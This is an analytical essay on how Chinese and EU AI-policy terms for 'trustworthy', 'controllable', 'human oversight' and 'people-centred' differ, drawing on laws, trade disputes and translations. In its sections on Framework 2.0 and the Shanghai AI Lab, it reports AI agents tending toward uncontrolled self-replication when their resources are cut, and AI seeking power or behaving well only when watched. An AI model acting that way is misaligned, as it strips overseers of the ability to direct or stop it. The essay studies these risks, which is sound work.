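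The human control items differ in scope. Under Article 14, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to monitor, interpret and override a high-risk system, in proportion to its risks and autonomy, and must be aware that they may rely on it too much. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, at least two competent people normally have to verify a match. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73* says that "natural persons" should be able to oversee a system's functioning. The annex's phrase about final authority is broader. It could mean that a doctor signs every diagnosis, or only that somebody can switch the system off. In Principle similarly describes the aim of EU oversight as keeping humans the "final arbiter" of how people use AI, but Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision.

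A person in the loop isn't enough to make a system trustworthy under either text. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, warns that adding a human to automated decisions doesn't by itself improve outcomes, and that organisations shouldn't use human involvement to deflect responsibility. An official who approves 300 decisions an hour, for example, has hardly any control over them despite having the final authority.

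Value alignment is harder to compare, because the term does not specify whose values count. Version 3.0's list of data risks warns that false or biased training data can impair a model's value alignment, reduce the accuracy and credibility of its output, and even lead it to produce illegal information (违法信息). In China, illegal information includes some political content. Value alignment in the Framework therefore probably covers both keeping a machine from disregarding human interests and keeping a chatbot from saying forbidden things. The word for "credibility" in this passage is 可信度, the noun from kexin, so kexin describes an answer that people can believe.

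### The evidence for trust under the Framework

The Framework can affect companies without being law. In *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), from the state broadcaster's 央视新闻, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said that regulators can use it as a yardstick and that companies which follow it will earn more credit with consumers. The Commission's reasoning in 2020 was similar, since it also expected sellers to benefit from buyers' trust.

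Li Yangchun, of a research institute that helped to write version 3.0, told China National Radio (2026) that the evidence comes from companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. The EU relies on much the same combination. But an official from the Cyberspace Administration's data centre said in the same report that testing has gaps, and that China urgently needs regular professional tests for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safety guardrails. Until those tests exist, a company can follow the Framework conscientiously and still have little evidence to show a sceptical customer.

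### Kexin and zhide xinlai

The UN's Chinese translators chose a different term for "trustworthy", zhide xinlai (值得信赖). 值得 means "to deserve" and 信赖 means "to trust and depend on", so the phrase expresses a favourable judgement. That makes it suitable for describing an old friend or a family doctor, and popular with advertisers. Kexin only means that someone or something can be believed. It can describe a statistic, a chip or a witness, without praising the witness's character.

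English has a similar distinction between "trusted" and "trustworthy". In *Security Engineering*, Ross Anderson illustrates it with a US National Security Agency employee who sells secret keys to a foreign diplomat. The employee is trusted, because he can do this damage only if the agency relies on him, but he isn't trustworthy. Kexin (可信) is a common translation of both adjectives, so a translator who used it for both would call the man both 可信 and not 可信. A careful translator would write that the agency trusts him (信任) but that he isn't worthy of trust (值得信赖).

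A third term, 可信赖, lies between the two. It combines the "-able" of kexin with the fuller word for trust.

| Chinese | Literal sense | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 可信 | that one can believe | Cybersecurity Law; CAICT's white paper; Framework 2.0 and 3.0; Xi's 2026 speech |
| 可信赖 | that one can trust and depend on | 2019 governance principles; Global AI Governance Initiative |
| 值得信赖 | worthy of trust | Resolution 78/265; many translations of the AI Act |

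In the Chinese text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Initiative's four-part formula contains none of these words. The term 可信赖 appears later, where the Initiative calls for AI technologies that people can audit, supervise, trace and trust. The 2019 principles use the same four Chinese adjectives in the same order.

Chinese translations of the AI Act are all unofficial and use different words for "trustworthy". 值得信赖 is common in Article 1, but some translators and journalists prefer 可信 or 可信赖, which are also common in Chinese titles of the 2019 Ethics Guidelines. A Chinese reader can therefore see the EU's term translated as 可信 in the title of the guidelines and as 值得信赖 in the law that developed from them.

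Chinese writers who use 可信 can mean more than the predictability of a machine. CAICT's five features include clear responsibility and inclusion, and TC260's annex includes values. 可信人工智能 has also become the standard name of a research field, and people choose it for that reason, much as English speakers say "trustworthy AI" without considering whether a machine can deserve trust. In Geopolitechs' translation of the regulator's statement on version 2.0, "trustworthy" appears where the leadership's formula has "reliable", so the two words are evidently interchangeable in a slogan.

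### A certified system that restricts lawful speech

The difference between the terms is clearest when a system works perfectly but does something objectionable. Suppose schools use an AI tutor that helps pupils write essays and then marks them. It gives the same essay the same mark every time, nobody has tampered with it, and it has every certificate it needs. It also fails any essay that criticises the city government, so pupils soon learn to write about other things. Such criticism is lawful, even in China, where Article 41 of the constitution gives citizens the right to criticise state bodies and officials.

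The tutor is kexin in the trusted-computing sense because it runs the expected software and does what its operator expects. Few pupils would call it zhide xinlai, but the city government might, since it can depend on the tutor to keep criticism out of the classroom. Whether the tutor is trustworthy still depends on who is trusting it, although the choice of word makes one answer sound more natural.

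The UN resolution's definition of safe, secure and trustworthy systems includes full respect for human rights, in both Chinese and English, so it would exclude the tutor. Changing the Chinese word for "trustworthy" from 值得信赖 to 可信 throughout the resolution would not alter that result.

In the EU, the tutor would count as high-risk because it evaluates pupils' work. From December 2027, when the high-risk rules apply, its provider will have to look for risks to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. A competent assessment should find the problem, but providers of educational systems assess themselves, so a careless or dishonest one could still attach the CE marking. The Act partly answers Laux and colleagues, because Article 82 lets authorities order changes to a system that meets all the requirements but still endangers fundamental rights. If the tutor only chatted and never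 marked essays, though, most of these duties would probably not apply, however badly it treated critics of the mayor.

In China, the tutor's restriction could help it pass. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) explains that providers of generative AI services that can influence public opinion must show before release that their models uphold core socialist values, avoid discrimination and respect individual rights. CSET notes that the standard for these services includes guidelines on how models should answer questions about China's political system and history. The standard also penalises a model that refuses too many permitted questions, so a regulator could object if the tutor rejected harmless complaints about potholes. The people who write and review the test questions, not the pupils, decide which essays count as harmless.

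## Controllable: control of supply and human control of AI

Kekong (可控) means "controllable", and Chinese policy texts use it for two different kinds of control. Supply control means that a state or an owner controls its own technology without depending on foreign suppliers. Human control means that people can direct, correct or stop an AI system. A Chinese hospital that rents a diagnostic program from an American company may have good human control, because its doctors can overrule the program, but it has no supply control, because the company can cut off the service. Switching to a Chinese supplier would solve the supply problem but wouldn't make the program any easier for doctors to overrule or stop.

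Kekong is easy to translate because the English "controllable" is just as vague. The translation neither merges it with another term nor splits it into two, so readers get no sign that it may refer to control over the supply of microchips in one text and human control of AI in another.

### The bank technology rules of 2014

Foreign governments first took serious notice of the phrase "secure and controllable" (安全可控) because of Chinese rules for banks. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance had given Chinese officials a reason to distrust foreign equipment, which China's large banks relied on heavily. KPMG's *Cyber Security and the Impact on Banks in China* (2015) lists two circulars that the China Banking Regulatory Commission (CBRC), then the banking regulator, issued afterwards. Document 39 set out the general policy of using "secure and controllable" technology,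 and Document 317 contained guidelines for 2014 and 2015. Regulation Tomorrow's *PRC banking regulators impose tougher IT security rules on Chinese banks* (2015) dates them to 3 September and 26 December 2014 respectively.

Document 39 told banks to raise the share of secure and controllable technology by at least 15 percentage points a year from 2015, to reach at least 75% in 2019. Banks therefore had to know which products counted, and the details in Document 317 alarmed suppliers. The regulator had not made the document public, but Regulation Tomorrow reported that suppliers would have to file their source code, the human-readable text of their programs. Akin Gump's *USTR Report Highlights Trade Concerns with China's Banking Opinions* reports that the US Trade Representative objected to demands for indigenous intellectual property, "controllable" supply chains, and service and research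 centres in China.

Most of these demands concern control of supply. A bank employee's ability to switch off a cash machine does not depend on whether the machine's intellectual property is Chinese. The demand to file source code is harder to classify, because an inspector can use the code to look for hidden access routes in any product, Chinese or foreign. Even then, the inspector is checking the supplier's honesty, which gives the bank employee no more control over the machine.

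The phrase changed almost at once in English. Out-Law News, a law firm's news service, reported that banks would have to buy "secure and reliable" equipment. "Reliable", which normally translates kekao (可靠), had replaced "controllable". The change removes the point of the dispute, so a reader might not see why American companies objected to the rule.

### The trade objections

The United States questioned the rules at the World Trade Organization (WTO), arguing that they would favour Chinese suppliers, though it did not dispute China's right to improve its cybersecurity. It said the rules might breach the ban on local content requirements and the duty to treat foreign goods no worse than domestic ones. They also seemed to conflict with China's promise, made when it joined the WTO, that state-owned companies would buy on commercial grounds.

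Banks were to submit plans for converting their systems by 15 March 2015 and start installing new ones on 1 April, Out-Law News reported, citing the *Financial Times*. On 13 April the regulators sent banks a notice suspending Document 317, which contained the detailed guidelines. *CBRC "Secure & Controllable" Guidelines Officially Suspended*, by USITO, an American technology trade group in Beijing, describes a meeting three days later between foreign associations and Zhao Zeliang, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration of China. Zhao said that parts of the guidelines did not fit China's national principles and needed revision, but that the government would still require the CBRC to improve the security of banks' technology. USITO reports no suspension of Document 39, which contained the 75% target.

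In September 2015, 18 American, European, Japanese, Canadian and Asian business associations sent the CBRC their views on the revision. SIFMA's *Comments on CBRC Draft Regulations Affecting Technology Purchases* (2015) contains their joint text, which never uses the word "controllable". They attacked the requirements instead:

- Software licences typically forbid a bank to disclose a supplier's code or to deposit it with a third party, so a bank that complied could face lawsuits.
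- Chinese encryption standards might not match international practice, which would worry regulators abroad.
- An international bank that uses one platform worldwide has fewer points for an attacker to try.
- Rules that name particular technologies go out of date faster than regulators can rewrite them.

These companies stood to lose sales, but the objection about licences doesn't depend on their motives, since anyone can check what a licence allows. The associations' argument for worldwide platforms is weaker as an objection to supply control, because it was about hackers and much of the Chinese concern was about suppliers. A single platform may give hackers fewer ways in, but it also lets one supplier, or the government with power over that supplier, disrupt every branch at once.

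The American and Chinese governments agreed later that month that cybersecurity rules for commercial purchases should not "unnecessarily" impose nationality-based conditions, a wording that left both sides plenty of room for interpretation. The WTO's *Minutes of the Meeting of 15-16 June 2016* (2016) show that the argument was still going on nine months later. Japan complained that the guideline demanded source code without specifying how much, and the European Union objected to source code disclosure and the use of indigenous technology. Canada said the measures might make Chinese banks less secure and asked whether the suspension was permanent. The Chinese delegate answered only that the revision had no timeline.

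### New wording for the same concern

Later Chinese laws and standards are the best evidence of what the objections achieved. The wording changed in several of them, but in different directions.

| Date | Text | Chinese wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| September and December 2014 | Bank documents 39 and 317 | 安全可控 (secure and controllable) | Targets for banks and demands on suppliers; regulators suspended 317 in April 2015 |
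| July 2015 | National Security Law, Article 25 | 安全可控 | National aim for core technology, critical infrastructure and data |
| November 2016 | Cybersecurity Law, Article 16 | 安全可信 (secure and trustworthy) | Governments must promote such products and services |
| May 2017 | Trial measures on security reviews | 安全性、可控性 (security, controllability) | Officials review purchases that may affect national security |
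| September 2018 | National standard GB/T 36630 | 安全可控 | Scores for processors, operating systems, office software and computers |
| April 2020 | Cybersecurity Review Measures | 安全性、开放性、透明性、来源的多样性 (security, openness, transparency, diversity of sources) | Replaced the 2017 measures |
| December 2023 | Official lists of evaluated products | 安全可靠 (secure and reliable) | Names of approved processors, operating systems and databases |

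Foreign pressure did not drive 安全可控 out of Chinese law. The National Security Law, adopted less than three months after the regulators suspended Document 317, contains the full phrase. The wording of the Cybersecurity Law is more likely to have been a concession, since "trustworthy" sounds less like a demand for Chinese ownership. But no official document attributes the choice of word to the objections, and Zhao didn't present it as a retreat. When the law passed, he told reporters that foreign companies were wrong to equate phrases like 安全可控 and 安全可信 with protectionism. If he considered both harmless, he had no reason to expect the change of wording to affect what companies had to do.

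The 2018 standard returned to the term 安全可控 and gave it a public definition, which critics of the bank rules had never had. A product is secure and controllable if it protects the user's authority over their data, control of the product, and freedom to choose another product. The syllable ke doesn't specify who is in control, but under this definition it is the user. The supplier might take that control away, for instance by operating a device remotely or by making a customer too dependent to leave. An American product could satisfy this definition in principle. But its score also depends partly on how far the supplier will open its design to inspection and how firmly it can guarantee future supply, and a company subject to American export controls can't promise much about future supply.

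A 2019 draft included "controllable" (可控) among the things officials examine in a security review, but by 2020 the word was gone, and the final measures list openness, transparency and diversity of sources instead. Under the same clause, officials must also consider the risk that political, diplomatic or trade factors interrupt supply. This wording expresses the worry behind supply control more plainly than 可控 did. The United States had placed Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, under export restrictions in May 2019, so the drafters had a recent example to draw on.

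Two official evaluation bodies published the December 2023 lists under the mildest name of all, 安全可靠, which the UN's translators chose for "safe, secure". Every processor on the first list came from a Chinese company. The *Financial Times* reported in March 2024 that government buyers had to choose from these "safe and reliable" products, which pushed Intel and AMD chips out of government computers. By then, a search for "controllable" would have missed the policy, and "secure and reliable", which had been a mistranslation in 2015, was in effect an accurate translation of the new name.

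The objections meant that, at least for a time, foreign suppliers did not have to file source code under Document 317 by the spring of 2015, but they didn't end the policy. Officials moved it from a bank circular into security reviews and procurement lists. They also changed the adjective and never explained why.

Other governments now have similar policies but use different terms for them. In May 2026, China complained at the WTO about a proposed revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act. *China Raises Concerns Over EU Cybersecurity Act Revision and Industrial Accelerator Act* (Feng, 2026) reports that the draft would let the EU designate countries as posing cybersecurity concerns and exclude those countries' "high-risk suppliers". The EU does not call this "controllable" technology, but the idea is similar, since a Chinese company could lose a telecoms equipment contract because of where it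 has its headquarters.

### What Xi meant by "controllable" AI

China's State Council, or cabinet, used the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控) in its AI development plan of July 2017. President Xi repeated it on 31 October 2018, at a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body. Sheehan suggests that such statements are about sovereign control over AI. If so, "controllable" AI continues the earlier idea of "controllable" banking technology.

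There is good evidence that people in China were using "controllable" at the time to mean control of supply rather than human control of AI. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) gives English excerpts from a white paper on AI security by CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy. The paper described China's AI industry as an inverted triangle, with many applications resting on a narrow base of foundational technology. It called for the "secure and controllable development" of sensors, smart chips and basic algorithms, and for an end to the "stranglehold" at the foundations of AI.

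In his 2018 speech, Xi also called for control of supply, demanding in a passage on innovation that China keep the key core technologies of AI firmly in its own hands (牢牢掌握在自己手里). He used "safe, reliable and controllable" later in the speech, at the end of a sentence about assessing and preventing AI's potential risks and protecting the people's interests and national security. In the next sentence, he called for research on legal, ethical and social problems. The 2017 plan uses the phrase in a similar context, after a warning that AI could affect jobs, privacy and international relations.

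Sheehan's own argument about anquan gives a reason to doubt the sovereign reading here. He argued that the word could not mean control of online content in the Third Plenum resolution, because the resolution dealt with content elsewhere. Xi likewise dealt with dependence on foreign technology elsewhere in his speech, so "controllable" in the sentence on risks probably meant something else. It needn't have meant that machines might escape human control, which the speech does not discuss. Chinese officials often call a risk 可控 when they mean that it is manageable, as English speakers say that a fire is under control. The same white paper uses this looser sense when it says regulators should keep the impact of new technology on industry and society "within the controllable range". Xi's formula most likely means that the state should keep AI's effects within bounds, which would include both supply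 control and human control without specifying either.

### Human control in the 2021 norms and the 2023 Initiative

Human control became explicit in September 2021, when an expert committee under the science ministry issued ethical norms for AI. One of the six basic norms is headed 确保可控可信, "ensure controllability and trustworthiness". Under this norm, people should be free to decide whether to accept AI services, and they should be able to break off an interaction with AI or halt an AI system's operation at any time. AI should also always remain under human control (始终处于人类控制之下).

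This is the clearest evidence that kekong can mean human control, because the norm mentions neither suppliers nor foreign countries. It also resembles ISO's definition of controllability, which depends on whether a human or another external agent can intervene in the system. A product made entirely of Chinese parts would violate the norm if its users couldn't turn it off. Sheehan calls the norm the first hint that worries about advanced AI were entering policy discussions. He also points out that it was soft law from one ministry, so it did not necessarily represent the leadership's view.

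Two years later, the leadership's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated the norms' demand in the same Chinese words. It gives research and development entities (研发主体) a duty that is not legally binding. In the official English version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, these entities should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" and make AI more explainable and predictable.

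The Initiative also covers supply, in the proposal before this one. It opposes "disrupting the global AI supply chain through technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", which plainly refers to American restrictions on chips. "Controllable" appears only in the introduction, in the list of four qualities, too far from either proposal for them to settle its meaning. A reader can cite the Initiative for either kind of control, but has to cite the right proposal, because the word "controllable" alone doesn't show which kind is meant.

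Chinese diplomats have since tied "controllable" more closely to human control. At a UN Security Council meeting in September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called for "peaceful, safe, and controllable" AI that stays under human control at all times, according to a summary in Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. Ma was mainly talking about lethal autonomous weapons, an arms race between major powers, and terrorists. In that context, human control means that a person, not a machine, decides whether to kill, which is a narrower and more urgent matter than whether a chatbot user can end a conversation.

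### How much Framework 2.0 adds

By September 2025, China's TC260 had addressed the risk of AI itself seeking control. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, in a passage quoted by Jiang, says that sudden leaps in AI's intelligence cannot be ruled out. An AI system might then acquire outside resources, copy itself, develop self-awareness and seek power, "creating risks of vying with humanity for control". Domestic production would not address this danger. The Framework's remedies are aimed at it, and include circuit breakers and a requirement in the annex that humans keep the final decision.

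Chinese laboratories have begun to measure parts of the problem. AI Safety in China describes a paper from the Shanghai AI Lab that placed AI agents in two realistic situations. In one, an agent could copy itself to better monitor a system under heavy load. In the other, someone was reducing the resources the agent ran on. The researchers split self-replication into four stages: noticing that the situation needs a response, intending to replicate, making a working copy, and checking that the copy has achieved its purpose. More than half of the 21 models tested showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. The scenarios were artificial, and showing a tendency in a test is very different from escaping, but the experiment shows that laboratories can test for "control" in this sense.

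Requirements have changed more slowly than vocabulary. A week after Framework 2.0 came out, TC260 published practice guidelines on responding to AI emergencies. They set four levels of severity and cover harmful content, leaked or tampered data, and cyberattacks but, as AI Safety in China notes, don't mention loss of control over AI. The October 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law added an article promising support for AI research and better risk monitoring and safety oversight, but created no new duties for developers. In 2025, then, concern about losing control of AI appeared in the standards committee's guidance but almost nowhere in the rules that Chinese companies had to follow.

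### Where supply control and human control meet

Some Chinese writers worry about losing control of both supply and AI, and treat the two problems together. In a 2025 interview summarised by AI Safety in China, Li Yan, of a prominent national security think tank, warned that people could lose control of advanced, self-learning systems and that rivalry between great powers could become uncontrollable. Li also described technological self-reliance as part of China's response to American policy. TC260's first Framework, published in 2024, listed the dangers that other countries cut off chips, software and tools and that AI contends with humans for control.

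A single event can also threaten both kinds of control. For example, a foreign company might run the AI system that balances a city's electricity grid and be able to change its software remotely. If the company sends a faulty update that the city's engineers can't reverse, the engineers lose human control of the system because they never had control of its supply. The 2018 standard fits this case well because it treats a supplier's remote operation of a product as harm to the user's control of it.

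In other cases, control of supply and human control conflict. A rule that forces hospitals to buy domestic systems improves control of supply, but it weakens human control if those systems have been tested less or lack a good way for doctors to intervene. Canada made a similar argument in 2016, when it said the bank rules might reduce the security they were supposed to protect. The effect of a stop mechanism also depends on who holds it. An emergency switch in California gives human control to the engineers who can press it, but it threatens the supply of a customer in Chengdu.

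Sheehan and Singer also list the fear that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". The Party's control depends on human control, because officials can't direct a system that nobody can direct. But a system can be under human control without being under the Party's. It could obey its operators perfectly while they used it against the Party's wishes, though Chinese regulators would certainly object. "Human control" is therefore a less political term than critics or admirers of the Chinese formula may assume, because it rules out a machine that acts for itself but doesn't specify which people the machine serves.

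### What the AI Act requires under "human oversight"

The EU's closest equivalent is "human oversight", which Article 14 of the AI Act requires for high-risk systems to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The article does not cover dependence on foreign suppliers, and an American or Chinese provider has the same duties as a German one.

Responsibility falls on the provider, which develops a system or puts its name on it, and on the deployer, such as a bank or an employer, which uses it. The table follows the 2024 text of the Act.

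| Who | What they must do | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use | 14(1) |
| Provider | Build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to take, or both | 14(3) |
| Provider | Enable overseers to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output and stay alert to their own tendency to trust it | 14(4) |
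| Provider | Enable overseers to decide against using the system, to disregard or reverse its output, and to halt it safely with a stop button or similar procedure | 14(4) |
| Provider | Explain the oversight measures in the instructions for use | 13(3) |
| Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | 26(2) |
| Deployer | Monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities if it may present a risk | 26(5) |
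| Deployer | In remote biometric identification, act on a match only after two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities | 14(5) |

When a bank uses a high-risk program to assess loan applications, the program's provider must show the loan officer enough to notice a strange score and must let the officer set that score aside. The bank must choose an officer who understands the program and whose manager will accept a decision against it. Even if the provider does its part, the bank could make the officer's oversight ineffective by allowing only 30 seconds per application. The Act therefore requires deployers to give the people overseeing the program authority and support as well as training, although it sets no minimum time for a decision.

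Article 14 is more precise than the Chinese norms of 2021, and it will be binding when the high-risk rules begin to apply in December 2027. But it gives power only to people who work for the deployer. The norms refer to people's freedom to refuse or stop using an AI service, which would apply to the loan applicant. European applicants must rely on other provisions for this protection, such as the data protection rules on fully automated decisions. China has a similar binding rule in its Personal Information Protection Law, which lets individuals refuse a company's decision if it was made solely by automated means and significantly affects them.

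Chinese law also requires a form of human intervention that European lawyers would hardly recognise as oversight under Article 14. The rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require platforms to set up mechanisms for manual intervention (人工干预) in prominent places such as front pages and lists of trending searches, so that these places show information in line with mainstream values. A person does overrule the machine, possibly many times a day, but the purpose is to protect the Party's idea of a healthy internet. The European loan officer intervenes to protect the applicant's rights and the bank's compliance.

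### Overseeing a system and controlling it

Oversight and control overlap, but each can exist without the other. A night guard watching camera screens oversees a building but may be unable to stop a fire, while a mechanical speed limiter can control a lift that nobody is watching. The AI Act's recitals use both words to explain the principle of human agency and oversight, under which humans should be able to appropriately control and oversee AI systems. The binding articles mainly use "oversight".

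The distinction matters more for advanced AI. Article 14 requires a stop button, trained staff and a safe halt, on the assumption that the system will stop when someone presses the button. These measures make sense for a program that reads X-rays, but they would give an overseer very little control over a system that had copied itself to another computer or that behaved well only while it was being watched.

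EU policy does address that danger, but under its rules for general-purpose models. The recital on systemic risks mentions unintended issues of control. The Code of Practice of July 2025, which model providers may sign to show compliance, makes loss of control one of four systemic risks that signatories must always assess. It describes this risk as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Framework 2.0 uses human control in much the same sense. Comparing the Framework with Article 14 alone would wrongly suggest that only China is concerned about runaway AI, and that the EU is concerned just with people who oversee AI carelessly, such as loan officers.

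Chinese has separate words for control and oversight. Control is 控制, the word in "under human control", and loss of control is 失控. Oversight is usually 监督, so unofficial Chinese versions of the AI Act tend to translate "human oversight", the subject of Article 14, as 人类监督 or 人工监督. The second translation can mislead slightly, because 人工 means "manual" here but "artificial" in 人工智能 (artificial intelligence).

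English readers of Chinese documents have more trouble, since translators also use "oversight" for other words. In the Third Plenum resolution, for example, it translates 监管, which the authorities carry out. The same English word can therefore describe a German bank employee checking a credit score and a Chinese ministry licensing chatbots. The Initiative asks for AI that people can supervise (可监督), right beside its demand for human control, but China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs translates this as "monitored", and the word "oversight" doesn't appear anywhere in the English version.

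Article 14 of the Act is titled "Human oversight" in English and *Contrôle humain* in French. *Contrôle* often means a check, as in a ticket inspection, and a French lawyer will read it that way. But it can also mean control in the stronger sense, so the French title looks closer to the Chinese 人类控制 than the English title does. The duties below the title determine what providers must do, and they are the same in both languages.

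### The British proposal of November 2026

Britain's AI diplomacy now emphasises control rather than oversight. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that nations must rally behind the core principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). His reason was that AI's development could outpace human control, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). "Control" here clearly means human control of AI rather than control of supply, since making all its own chips would not bring Britain any closer to satisfying the principle.

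Burnham wants to turn the principle into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks among the compact's elements. The Prime Minister's Office calls human intervention "human oversight". The proposal's headline uses a strong word, but the measures under it are more familiar, much like the EU's arrangement for high-risk systems. Whether intervention amounts to control will depend on what the compact requires of the most capable systems, for which a stop button may not be enough.

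China belongs to the G20, and Burnham's principle is almost the same as the sentence Chinese officials have used since 2021. The United States and China had already agreed on a narrow case of it, human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A general sentence about human control should therefore be easy for Beijing to accept, but the measures are likely to be harder. Under TC260's emergency guidelines, companies should report significant incidents to Chinese regulators. Sharing such reports with other governments or admitting independent inspectors would be a much larger step.

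The Chinese text of any compact would also need to make clear which kind of control it means. If it said only that AI must be 可控 ("controllable"), a government could sign it and cite its domestic chip industry as evidence of progress, because the term can also refer to control of supply. The clause from the 2021 norms, 始终处于人类控制之下 ("always under human control"), would make clear that the danger is a machine nobody can direct.

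## Human-centred and people-centred

Governments use "human-centric", "human-centred" and "people-centred" to describe whom AI should serve. This is different from human control, since an AI system can be fully under human control and still serve only the people who control it. The terms can refer to each person individually, a nation's people collectively, or all of humankind. The usual Chinese term, yi ren wei ben (以人为本), literally "taking people as the root", can have all three meanings, partly because the noun ren (人) has the same form for one person, several people and the human species.

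### The individual in the EU's "human-centric"

"Human-centric" isn't much clearer by itself, and the AI Act uses it in Article 1 without defining it. A recital adds that AI should serve as a tool for people, with the ultimate aim of increasing human well-being, which is wording a Chinese official could also accept.

The focus on the individual appears in the texts behind the Act. In April 2019 the European Commission issued a communication on "human-centric" AI together with the expert group's Ethics Guidelines. The glossary of the Guidelines defines a human-centric approach as one that respects fundamental rights, which it bases on human dignity. Under the Guidelines, respect for dignity rules out treating people as "objects to be sifted, sorted, scored, herded, conditioned or manipulated".

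The rights are set out in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which the Act cites and which binds the EU's institutions. Each person holds them separately, so a benefit to the majority doesn't cancel them. But under Article 52, a law may restrict most of them if it leaves the essence of the right intact, serves a general interest or protects other people's rights, and goes no further than necessary. An EU lawyer judging whether a system is human-centric will therefore look at what it does to a particular person and whether a less restrictive measure would have worked.

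### A root for rulers

The classical source of *yi ren wei ben* is the *Guanzi*, a book of statecraft named after Guan Zhong, a chief minister who died in 645 BC. It advises a ruler who wants to dominate the other states to begin by taking people as the root, because the state is secure only when the root is in order. Qi Zhixiang (2021), in *以人為本*, reads this as advice written from the ruler's standpoint, in which caring for people is a way to win their support. The book recommends light taxes and help for orphans and the sick, but it also tells rulers to work against people's inclinations, teaching them to toil when they want ease and to face death when they want to live.

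Chinese philosophers distinguish ren (人) from min (民). Li Cunshan (2005), in *“人本”与“民本”*, explains that ren means human beings as opposed to gods and things, while min means the people as opposed to the state and its rulers. Old texts often used the words interchangeably, and in most of them, including the *Guanzi*, 以人为本 ("taking ren as the root") meant 以民为本 ("taking the people as the root"). Li suggests that one Tang dynasty official wrote ren instead of min probably because min was taboo, as it was part of the name of a former emperor, Li Shimin. The term's meaning had therefore shifted within Chinese more than a thousand years before anyone translated it for an AI policy.

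### The Communist Party's two phrases

The Party took up the phrase in 2003. A collection of President Hu Jintao's remarks from Beijing Forestry University, *胡锦涛总书记论科学发展观*, quotes that year's Third Plenum on the need to "uphold" yi ren wei ben (坚持以人为本) and pursue balanced, sustainable development. China Daily's *科学发展观 Scientific Outlook on Development* (2008) translated the idea as "people-orientated". At the time, the main contrast was with economic output. Yue Jinglun's *中国发展概念的再定义* describes the new policy as a reaction to 25 years in which officials had chased GDP figures while inequality and pollution grew. The slogan did not contrast individuals with the state or humans with machines.

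Hu's 2004 definition begins with the all-round development of human beings (人) but soon turns to "the people" (renmin, 人民). Hu says officials should start from the people's fundamental interests and secure their economic, political and cultural "rights and interests" (权益).

Renmin refers to a political collective. In Chinese one can say 一个人, "a person", but not 一个人民 for one member of the people. Yang Jinhai, who was deputy secretary-general of the Party's translation bureau, writes in *“以人为本”与“为人民服务”辨析* (2008) that in older Party usage renmin was mainly the opposite of "enemy", so it left some residents out. By 2008, in Yang's account, it covered practically every member of society who took part in building socialism. Yang considers yi ren wei ben wider still, since it includes human rights and the interests of each member of society, although under socialism it mainly means putting renmin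 first.

Since 2015, President Xi's preferred phrase has been 以人民为中心, "taking the people as the centre". Official translators use "people-centred" for both this phrase and yi ren wei ben, so the English does not distinguish them.

| Term | Who is at the centre | Usual translation |
|---|---|---|
| human-centric (EU) | Each person, as a holder of rights | 以人为本, in unofficial Chinese versions |
| 以人为本 | Human beings, whether one, many or all | people-centred |
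| 以人民为中心 | The people, as a political collective | people-centred |

The choice between the Chinese phrases seems to depend on the audience. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, written for domestic officials, uses 以人民为中心. The four texts on international AI governance that China sent to a UN commission later that year never use that phrase, and three of them use 以人为本. When both are translated as "people-centred", English readers can't see the difference.

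Some Chinese scholars use yi ren wei ben in a sense close to the EU's. Xu Chun's *以人为本与人类中心主义辨析* (2004) includes human dignity, equal human rights and individuality in the term's modern meaning, and adds the survival of humankind as an ultimate concern. It also distinguishes the term from 人类中心主义, "anthropocentrism", the belief that nature exists for human use. That may be one reason translators avoid a literal Chinese version of "human-centric", which would sound like the attitude environmental philosophers criticise.

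### The clause in the 2023 Initiative

The first proposal in the Global AI Governance Initiative puts yi ren wei ben in quotation marks, as a phrase readers should recognise. The table shows the Chinese text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs beside the ministry's official English version.

| Chinese | Official English | Closer translation |
|---|---|---|
| “以人为本”理念 | a people-centered approach | the idea of "taking people as the root" |
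| 增进人类共同福祉 | increasing the wellbeing of humanity | increasing the common wellbeing of humankind |
| 保障社会安全 | ensuring social security | ensuring the safety of society |
| 尊重人类权益 | respecting the rights and interests of humanity | the same |
| 有利于人类文明进步 | beneficial to human civilization | beneficial to the progress of human civilisation |

The Initiative treats wellbeing as the goal, and the safety of society and the rights and interests of humanity as premises (前提), meaning conditions that must hold as countries develop AI. It doesn't rank the two premises.

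"Social security" is a mistranslation of 社会安全, and "public safety" would have been much closer. China's emergency response law uses the Chinese term for a class of emergencies separate from natural disasters, accidents and epidemics, and a 2006 national plan gives terrorist attacks as an example. The mistranslation is easy to overlook because "social security" suggests pensions, which would fit well between "people-centered" and "wellbeing".

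The translator may have joined the dictionary equivalents of 社会 and 安全. In Taiwan, 社會安全 does mean welfare, and a section of the constitution with that title deals with labour protection and social insurance, but Beijing's translators are unlikely to have used it as a model. Nobody has corrected the English. In November 2025, two years after the Initiative came out, China sent the same wording to the UN commission, with the Chinese in the same file.

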